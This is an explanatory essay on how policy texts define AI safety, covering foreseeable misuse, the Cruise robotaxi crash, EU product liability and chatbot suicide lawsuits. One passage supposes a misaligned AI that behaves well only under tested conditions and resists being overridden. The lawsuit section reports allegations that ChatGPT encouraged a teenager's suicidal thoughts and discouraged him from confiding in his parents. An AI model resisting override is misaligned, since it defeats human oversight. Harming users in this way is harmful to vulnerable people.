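# AI Safety as Not Endangering People Under Expected Conditions: Human Review and Measures Proportionate to Risk

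## What do policy documents mean by a safe AI system?

Many policy documents on artificial intelligence (AI) call a system safe if it does not endanger people, property or the environment when used under the conditions its developers expect. They usually add that developers should minimize unintended harm, that people should be able to check what the system does and stop it, and that safety measures should be stricter where the risk is greater.

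A delivery van might have a camera that reads speed-limit signs and software that slows the van to match. The software is safe in this sense if it endangers nobody on the roads and in the weather its maker designed it for. The maker should look for ways it could fail by accident, and the driver should be able to brake or switch the software off. Software that drives the van by itself should pass harder checks than software that only beeps.

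Engineers and lawmakers applied much the same standard to kettles, cars and machine tools long before anyone applied it to AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from those earlier uses.

### The vocabulary of risk

Harm means injury or damage to people, property or the environment. EU law also counts damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy or equal treatment. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety using terms like these in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025). He gives the example of a system that misclassifies a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is a hazard even on an empty road, and it causes harm if the vehicle hits someone as a result.

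Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidance for industry, also uses this definition in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI guidance. Suppose, for illustration, that the van's software misreads a sign on one foggy trip in 1,000, and one misreading in 500 ends in a crash that injures somebody. Multiplying the two gives a probability of one injury in 500,000 foggy trips. At that probability, the risk is small if the typical injury is a bruise and much larger if it is a death.

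Now suppose the maker adds an alarm, and drivers who hear it correct nine misreadings out of ten. That leaves one injury in five million foggy trips. Engineers call the risk that remains after safety measures the residual risk. NIST wants companies that supply AI systems to document it, both to tell users what could still go wrong and because doing so makes suppliers think the product through.

These calculations look more exact than they are. Habli points out that risk depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data or how people will actually use a tool, so he calls risk a social construct rather than an objective quantity. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk properly does not show whether the risk is high or low.

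The provider and the deployer share the work of managing the risk. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer (the delivery firm in the example) uses it in its own work. This split causes problems. NIST observes that developers often do not know how their customers will use a system, and that customers may not notice that their own use brings risks the developer never considered. For example, a delivery firm in a foggy valley may buy software that its provider tested in a desert.

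Human oversight is the ability of people to monitor a system, overrule it and stop it. The van driver with a foot near the brake exercises it, and so does an engineer at headquarters who watches the whole fleet and withdraws a faulty update. Human review is a form of oversight in which a person checks a particular output or action, as when a clerk reads each letter a system drafts before it goes out.

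### Four versions of the standard

The European version comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy systems have to meet seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety". This requirement covers a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, along with accuracy, reliability and reproducible results, to minimise and prevent harm, including unintentional harm. The full text of the Guidelines adds that a system should do what it is supposed to do without harming living beings or the environment, and that safety measures should be proportionate to the risk, which depends on the system's capabilities. In July 2020 the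 group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

On 22 May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. Under principle 1.4, AI systems should work properly and "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The governments revised the text in May 2024 to take account of generative AI. Among other changes, they addressed use outside a system's intended purpose and called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

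NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released on 26 January 2023, takes its definition of safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical specification. A safe system should not, under defined conditions, lead to "a state in which human life ..." (quoted in NIST, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023).

Habli's definition is the shortest: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". It is an academic proposal that no government has to follow. The other definitions have no legal force either. The expert group gave advice, NIST offers its framework for voluntary use, and an OECD recommendation is a political commitment. Where laws have adopted the same ideas, the duties come from those laws.

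| Text | Conditions covered | Harms counted | Role of people | Proportionality to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's Guidelines (European Commission) | Operation as intended, plus failures that call for a fallback | Harm to living beings and the environment, unintended harm included | Oversight is a requirement of its own, with a human in the loop, on the loop or in command | Safety measures depend on the size of the risk |
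| Principle 1.4 (OECD) | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, other adverse conditions | "Safety and/or security risks", without a list | People can override, repair or retire the system | Risks must not be "unreasonable"; mechanisms "as appropriate" |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 (NIST) | "Defined conditions" | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | None in the definition; NIST adds shutdown, modification and human intervention | None in the definition; NIST adds the most thorough process where death or serious injury is possible |
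| Freedom from unacceptable risk (Habli) | The technical, physical and social setting of use | Physical and psychological harm, property, the environment; wider social harms where they bear on safety | Affected people, or those they trust to represent them, help decide which risks are acceptable | No separate rule; the judgement weighs risks against benefits |

The differences in the first column matter most in practice. The phrase "defined conditions" leaves open who defines them, and a provider who defines them narrowly is accountable for less. The OECD's governments partly addressed this problem by including foreseeable misuse. NIST addresses it outside its framework's sentence on safety, under robustness, where it says that a system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings.

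The definitions also differ in which harms they count. A hiring tool that turns down qualified women does not endanger anyone's life, health or property in any ordinary sense, so it can meet the ISO definition of safety. NIST would still object to the tool, but on grounds of fairness, which it lists as a separate characteristic of trustworthy systems. The expert group also separates fairness from safety. Habli notes that some writers want to extend "safety" to cover discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Whatever these problems are called, he argues, safety engineers should consider them and include them in safety work where they help to cause harm. A narrow list is easier to work with, since engineers can test for crashes and burns more easily than for damage to democracy, but the word "safe" on a product then means less than many buyers will think.

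The texts also give people two different roles. Most treat them as operators, and the expert group uses three phrases to describe how directly those operators are involved. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop takes part in the design and monitors the system as it runs, and a human in command decides whether and when to use it. Habli focuses on the people who might get hurt, such as patients or pedestrians, whose role is to help decide how much risk is too much. These roles are separate, so a hospital could have excellent operators without ever consulting its patients.

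NIST's text may change, because the agency is revising version 1.0. According to the opening page of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), part of the brief comes from the White House, which told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these is in the definition of safety. The newest announcement on the framework's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is an April 2026 concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, which is a supplement and not a new version. The framework's name may also change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST renamed its topic page,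 now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), but at the end of that month still listed the AI Risk Management Framework there under its old title.

### No danger, or no unreasonable danger?

The definitions use two different kinds of test. The ISO test is absolute. A system passes only if it endangers no one under any of a defined set of conditions, such as dry roads, daylight and speeds up to 80 kilometres an hour, so a single counterexample is enough to fail it. The OECD's test and Habli's are relative. A system passes if its risk is no greater than some limit, even if everyone knows that it will sometimes hurt people.

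The van with the alarm has one injury in five million foggy trips, so it fails the absolute test if C includes fog. If the provider removes fog from C, fog no longer counts against the van, even though the van is unchanged and drivers who go out in fog anyway are as exposed as before. Removing fog gains the provider little under the OECD's wording, because driving in fog is foreseeable. The test under that wording is whether one injury in five million trips is reasonable, which requires someone to decide what rate is acceptable.

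When both tests cover the same conditions, the absolute test is stricter, because a system that never endangers anyone poses no risk that could exceed T. When they cover different conditions, passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, since a system can be safe within a narrow set of conditions but dangerous just outside it.

The tests also call for different evidence. Trials can refute an absolute claim but never establish it, because even after a million trips without an injury, the next could cause one. Statistics can support a relative claim. By a common rule of thumb, if n independent trips pass without an injury, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To support a limit of one injury in five million foggy trips, a provider would therefore need about 15 million foggy trips without an injury, and they would have to resemble the trips that customers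 will make. This helps explain why engineers rely on simulation and arguments about design as well as road tests. Even then, Habli would have them state how confident they are and set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that others can challenge.

Even the absolute test needs T, because whoever applies it has to decide how much danger counts. Every moving van endangers people a little, so no van would pass if "endangered" meant any danger at all. NIST in effect accepts this. Its framework quotes the absolute definition, but it also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive and waste scarce resources, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate within the law.

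The ISO wording still differs from a relative test in one way. It is about a state of danger, which can end without anyone being hurt, so a van that narrowly misses a cyclist has already failed. In a relative test, the near miss is only evidence about R. The ISO wording is more useful for an engineer who wants to find faults before they injure people.

The relative test also has a weakness in the word "unreasonable". The commentary to the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers readers to consumer-protection law, which already identifies unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to work out how far that law applies to AI. When someone calls a risk acceptable, Habli asks to whom it is acceptable and given what else. British safety law requires risk to be reduced until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a rule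 known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

### Where the standard comes from

The OECD had good reason to look to consumer law. The US Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury" from consumer products. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which Habli credits for the classic approach, William Lowrance held that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. He separated measuring a risk, which is work for scientists, from judging whether to accept it, which is a matter of values on which scientists have no special authority. Habli's insistence on consulting those affected follows from that distinction.

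Standards bodies then adopted the idea in ISO/IEC Guide 51, their handbook for anyone who writes safety into a standard. Its 1999 edition defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and its 2014 edition changed "unacceptable risk" to "risk which is not tolerable". AI policy has since borrowed the guide's definitions of harm, hazard and risk with few changes. The absolute wording also has a history in engineering, as earlier ISO standards on systems and software contained almost the same sentence.

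The EU's 2001 product safety directive combines an absolute test of safety with a relative one. It defines a product as safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, it presents no risk (the absolute test) or only the minimum risks compatible with its use (the relative test).

These ideas developed for products with a known purpose. A kettle's maker can list most of what people will do with it, including foolish uses. For an AI system that reads road signs, the list is longer but still possible to write. It is much harder to write for models whose developers, as Habli notes, often present them as having no particular context of use.

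### Two meanings of proportionality

The texts in the table use proportionality to mean that greater risks call for stronger safety measures. The OECD commentary says only that some risks need a higher standard of prevention than others. NIST goes further, allowing less attention for low-risk systems and calling for the most thorough treatment of the highest risks. Where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, it says development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risks.

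Lawyers use "proportionate" differently, to describe a measure that does not go beyond what its aim requires. UNESCO applied this sense to AI in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which 193 member states adopted. Under the Recommendation, whoever chooses an AI method should be able to show that it is appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights, suits the context and has a sound scientific basis. UNESCO's test starts with whether to use a system at all, whereas the first sense of "proportionate" takes the system as given and concerns how carefully to guard it.

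How many safeguards a system needs is a separate question from whether it should be used at all. A school that scans pupils' faces to charge them for lunch runs almost no risk of injuring anyone, so light safety measures are enough. But a plastic card would work as well and intrude less, so under UNESCO's principle the school should probably use the card, however safe the scanner is. Software that plans radiotherapy has a plainly legitimate aim and may well be the best means to it, but it needs heavy safeguards because a mistake could kill. NIST also briefly touches on the legal sense of proportionality when it says that everyone involved shares the duty to decide whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose.

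Under the EU treaties, the legal rule also applies to the Union's own measures, which may not exceed what their objectives require. A regulator who demanded a clinical trial for a spelling checker would therefore violate proportionality in both senses. Habli also worries that a safety measure might itself limit people's freedom unjustly or deepen existing inequalities. For example, a system that locked the van's doors in fog would prevent crashes but also restrict people's freedom.

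### "AI safety" as a research field

AI researchers often use the phrase differently, to mean keeping advanced systems from pursuing goals that their developers did not intend (researchers call such systems misaligned) and preventing catastrophes on the scale of whole societies. The hazard comes more from the system's own tendencies than from a poor fit between a product and its surroundings. A misaligned system might behave well under every condition that its developers thought to define and test. It might also resist the override on which the OECD's principle depends, whereas a van's software has no goals that would lead it to resist being switched off. Habli thinks that part of this debate has become "an unhealthy fixation on existential threats", but he also criticises those who play down the pressing dangers of AI already in use. His definition would nonetheless cover a catastrophe,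 as a harm of the greatest severity.

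## Under which conditions must an AI system be safe?

No provider can promise that an AI system will be safe whatever people do with it, so every promise of safety comes with a description of the use it covers. Lawyers and engineers use three such descriptions: the intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse and the operational design domain. A provider can influence some of these much more than others.

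### Who describes the conditions

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including "the specific context and conditions of use". According to *Article 3*, the page of the European Commission's online guide that reproduces the Act's definitions, this purpose is whatever the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation. The provider writes all of these, but because advertisements count as well as the manual, a company can't advertise a chatbot as a companion for lonely teenagers and then rely on a line in the manual that limits it to office work.

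Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It doesn't require bad intent. A nurse who uses an adult dosing tool for a child because it is the only one on the ward's computer misuses it in this sense. The provider has to identify such cases itself, but the test is what a provider ought to have foreseen, so a regulator or a court can later find that it overlooked an obvious one.

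The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. SAE International's standard J3016 uses it for the conditions a driving system was designed to work in, such as the area, time of day, type of road or weather. The manufacturer defines the domain, and a regulator can narrow it when granting a permit. A robotaxi's intended purpose might be to carry passengers around a city, while its operational design domain might be certain streets, at up to 35 miles an hour, without heavy fog. Sensors can often detect that a car has left its domain, whereas software can't easily determine why somebody is using it. But a domain mostly describes surroundings, and it can't list everything that other people might do there.

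The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It must then estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, account for what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and take measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

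These steps address misuse less than intended use. Tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against thresholds suited to that purpose, but the article has no matching sentence about misuse. The rules also do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, they apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

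### How a few uses can cause half the failures

Conditions that a provider leaves out can matter a great deal even if people rarely meet them. Suppose a company sells an app that reads medicine labels aloud to blind people. In tests on printed labels, the app reads out a wrong dose once in 1,000 uses. On handwritten labels, which the company hasn't tested, it does so once in 20. About 2 per cent of the labels customers scan are handwritten, so these labels account for about half of the app's wrong doses.

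Out of 100,000 uses, 98,000 involve printed labels and produce 98 wrong doses. The other 2,000 involve handwriting and produce 100 wrong doses, just over half of the total. The overall failure rate is therefore 0.198 per cent, almost twice the rate the company found in its tests.

If a is the failure rate in tested conditions, b the rate outside them and p the share of use that falls outside, the overall failure rate is (1 − p)a + pb. Half of all failures come from outside the tested conditions when p = a/(a + b). Here b is 50 times a, so this happens when p is 1 in 51, or about 2% of use. The table varies p and holds a and b fixed.

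| Share of use outside tested conditions | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.149% | 34% |
| 2% | 0.198% | 51% |
| 5% | 0.345% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.590% | 85% |

The company has a good estimate of a because it measured it, but it has to guess p and b. If the app misreads one handwritten label in ten, the total rises from 198 wrong doses to 298, and tests on printed labels would not reveal this. Halving the error rate on printed labels would prevent 49 wrong doses, while halving it on handwritten labels would prevent 50. The second improvement would probably take less effort, since a system that fails once in 20 uses tends to have more obvious faults to fix.

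The company could add "for printed labels only" to its instructions and truthfully claim a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but this would make its customers no safer, just as leaving fog out of the van's conditions made no driver safer. Many customers can't follow the instruction because they can't see whether a label is handwritten. Using the app on handwriting is therefore clearly foreseeable misuse, although the customers have done nothing wrong.

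### How a provider can narrow its duties

Under the AI Act, the stated purpose also helps to determine whether a system counts as high-risk. (Since July 2026, it also matters more for whether part of a product counts as a safety component.) Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse only for high-risk systems. If a provider's stated purpose keeps its system out of that class, none of Article 9 applies, including the duty to consider misuse.

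CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Suppose Microsoft's acceptable-use policy forbids customers from filtering job applications with Copilot, but someone at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Screening applicants is a high-risk use. By changing the intended purpose, the employer may legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, and may not notice. A lawyer at the firm William Fry calls these rules a potential "massive time bomb".

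Microsoft would no longer count as the provider of that system. Ordinarily, the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, explain known limitations and allow access for testing. But the amended Act lifts this duty if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a policy could leave the employer responsible for the risks of a model it didn't build and has few documents about.

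This arrangement is defensible because Microsoft can't test Copilot for every job customers might give it, and an employer who ignores a clear prohibition knows its own hiring process better than Microsoft does. A narrow purpose can also be honest and useful, as when a provider warns that it hasn't tested a system on children. The arrangement works badly if the provider expects customers to ignore the restriction, does nothing to enforce it and keeps earning money from the use. The definition of intended purpose covers a forbidden use if the provider advertises it, but not if the provider says nothing about it beyond the prohibition in the manual.

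### The ban on intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and a system's stated purpose alone no longer determines whether it is allowed.

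A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to make such material, for example an app that offers to undress people in photographs. Under the European Union's amended text, a provider without that intent also breaks the ban if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

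If a company sells a photo editor for tidying up holiday pictures, and users find that a simple request turns a swimsuit picture into a nude, the company can't defend itself by pointing to the editor's stated purpose. Under the regulation, foreseeability depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions, all of which a regulator can examine. The word "reproducible" excludes a one-off result, but not one that many users can obtain. If someone has to retrain the model extensively before it will produce nudes, that is probably a "significant technical modification", which puts the result outside this part of the ban.

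The company can still sell its editor if the safeguards are good enough. The regulation's introductory text lists examples, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and restricting use. Restrictions on use therefore count as safeguards, but the ban also calls for technical measures. The safeguards have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them, and the provider has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The company may well have complied with the law if a determined user gets past a good filter after a week's work, but it almost certainly hasn't if it leaves the same weakness unfixed after hundreds of complaints.

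The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the introductory text also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, so the ban is less strict than the article alone suggests. Regulators must decide how much reduction is sufficient, and the ban is too new for them to have shown what they will accept.

The rule is narrower for deployers than for providers, who have to think about what strangers may do with their systems. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so an employee who accidentally gets an indecent image while editing a company brochure has not broken it.

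### The Cruise accident

Foreseeability is harder to judge when the danger comes from a chain of events on the road. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two reports into a single timeline.

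The robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars pulled away towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk against the signal and crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the robotaxi kept accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was in its lane. Koopman notes that California's traffic rules tell drivers to slow down or otherwise take care in that situation.

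Oncoming traffic blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 miles an hour. The robotaxi's software had projected paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility of one. About two seconds after the Nissan hit her, she entered the robotaxi's lane, some 21 feet ahead of it. The robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked at once. It sent the command to brake about half a second later, struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her with a front wheel.

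The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact and almost immediately set off again. Its software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact and started its fallback, which was to pull over to the side of the road. Engineers call the stopped state that a fallback aims for a "minimal risk condition". The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped because the software detected a slipping wheel, and by Koopman's account it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Staff at a remote centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already moving again. The woman survived with serious injuries.

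Exponent named three errors that led the robotaxi to drive on, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. Yet Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the sense of a broken part or a programming fault. Nothing in Koopman's account suggests that the robotaxi had left its operational design domain. California had allowed Cruise to operate without a safety driver, the car was driving well below the 25 mph speed limit, and the reports don't mention the weather or the darkness as a cause. The car could seriously injure someone while working as designed, apparently in the conditions it was designed for.

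Whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. People at Cruise thought it was unforeseeable. Staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact and used the phrase "insane hypothetical", while the chief executive described the accident as an extremely rare edge case. They have a point if the event is the exact sequence, in which a hit-and-run driver knocks a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. But a person suddenly entering the robotaxi's lane from the next one is an ordinary hazard of city driving. Koopman points out that the woman might have seen the Nissan coming and run back. Exponent conceded that the car's failure to anticipate that she might return to its lane contributed to the accident.

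The broader description is better for judging safety. Nearly every accident is unique in its details, so a provider required to foresee only exact sequences of events would have to foresee almost nothing. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. This finding counts against Cruise as much as for it, because the car had much of the information needed to predict danger.

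The case against Cruise is even stronger for the dragging. The car had made its emergency stop because its designers had programmed it to treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. After a car hits such an obstacle, a person may obviously be lying underneath it. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman thinks the car should have waited for the remote staff, even if that blocked traffic for a while.

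Cruise paid for both investigations, and Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places, so Koopman recommends reading both reports as the most favourable account the company could give. This makes their concessions more convincing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the accident.

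### Liability in the EU

Safety rules are meant to prevent such injuries, and liability law determines who pays for them afterwards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A directive from 1985 still governs older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and counts medically recognised damage to mental health as injury. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

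A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, as well as the needs of its intended users, its ability to keep learning after sale, and other factors. The 1985 directive already referred to the use that one could reasonably expect people to make of a product. According to the new directive's introductory text, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, for example by a child or by a machine operator whose concentration lapses. The text also states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

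The company with the label-reading app would therefore get little protection from the words "for printed labels only". The manufacturer of a defective robotaxi also couldn't reduce what it owed an injured pedestrian by blaming a hit-and-run driver, because another person's contribution to the accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A court might award less if the pedestrian had crossed against the signal, since the victim's own fault can reduce that liability. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which is much harder than proving that its own staff considered an accident unrealistic.

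The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. The manufacturer then has to rebut this presumption. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider who skipped the analysis of foreseeable misuse could face this presumption in court as well as a fine.

### The chatbot lawsuits

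In the United States, the argument over misuse is most heated in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them how he felt. They sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

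Adam's parents argue that he used ChatGPT much as its makers expected people to use it. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their strict-liability claim is that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They also argue that OpenAI had a safer design available. Bloomberg Government reports their allegation that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

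OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied responsibility and argued that the harm resulted at least in part from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

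California's standard jury instructions require a company that relies on misuse as a complete defence to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that a jury should treat it as the sole cause of the harm. A breach of the terms of use is not enough to prove this. Teenagers use chatbots, and people in despair confide in them, regardless of the terms. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published "Helping people when they need it most", a post describing plans to improve ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

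Both publications came out after Adam's death, so they don't establish what OpenAI should have foreseen while he was using ChatGPT. But they make it hard to describe suicidal users as an extraordinary case. OpenAI's argument about what caused his death seems stronger. A jury would have to weigh the chatbot's alleged encouragement against its referrals to help and Adam's earlier history, and could find that several things contributed.

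The misuse argument fits some of the other cases less well. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT led him into dark philosophical conversations without his asking. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced the case in October with two others, whose plaintiffs say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. These are one side's allegations, but if the Habib family's are true, Mathias began by discussing books and philosophy with ChatGPT, which is hardly misuse.

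OpenAI's second defence is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), this would mean that product liability law, with its stricter standards, does not apply. The families respond that they are suing over design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Even if OpenAI won this point, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, which require them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

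In an earlier ruling that favours the families, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court treated the Character.AI app as a product for the purposes of a strict-liability claim over the death of a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots (K&L Gates, *AI Product Liability*, 2026). But the court was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, and the claim never reached a verdict because Character.AI settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that American courts are starting to ask whether a particular feature resembles something product liability law already covers, such as a warning, a safeguard or a default setting, rather than whether software in general is a product. Foreseeable misuse is part of that inquiry.

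No jury has yet decided the Raine case. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers it and other cases, which Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco now handles together, and the litigation could last for years. In July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News. In August Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

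A federal court in San Francisco is hearing a separate case over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams. A state lawsuit concerns her death. In April 2026 the federal judge declined to wait for the state courts, finding "substantial doubt" that they would resolve every issue in the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

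Foreseeability is harder to establish when a user harms other people. In Florida, a woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As with Cruise, whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. OpenAI could hardly have predicted this particular shooting, but it could expect a few of its hundreds of millions of users to discuss violence before committing it. Even if a court accepts the broader description, it still has to decide what a company that expects such conversations must do about any one of them.

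## How can harm that nobody intended be reduced?

A provider that foresees its system might hurt someone still has to work out why that would happen and then change something to prevent it. Engineers have routines for this, most of them older than AI. These routines start from the ways a well-meant system can go wrong.

### Where unintended harm comes from

Developers often can't measure what they want, so they train a system on something measurable that usually goes with it. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care, and its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment, a seemingly reasonable stand-in for illness. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so sick Black patients got scores that were too low. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who reported the problem in *Science*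 in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted them well.

Other systems have a sensible goal but meet conditions unlike their training data. In 2018 and 2019, clinics in Thailand tried a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It had performed well on clear pictures, but nurses in the clinics often worked in rooms they could not fully darken, and in the first six months the system rejected about a fifth of their pictures as too poor to grade. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if their eyes were healthy. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution,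 advises using a system only in environments and contexts for which it has been validated.

Systems that each work as designed can also do damage together. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program sold faster or slower depending on the market's trading volume in the previous minute. According to regulators, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, but it recovered most of the loss within minutes.

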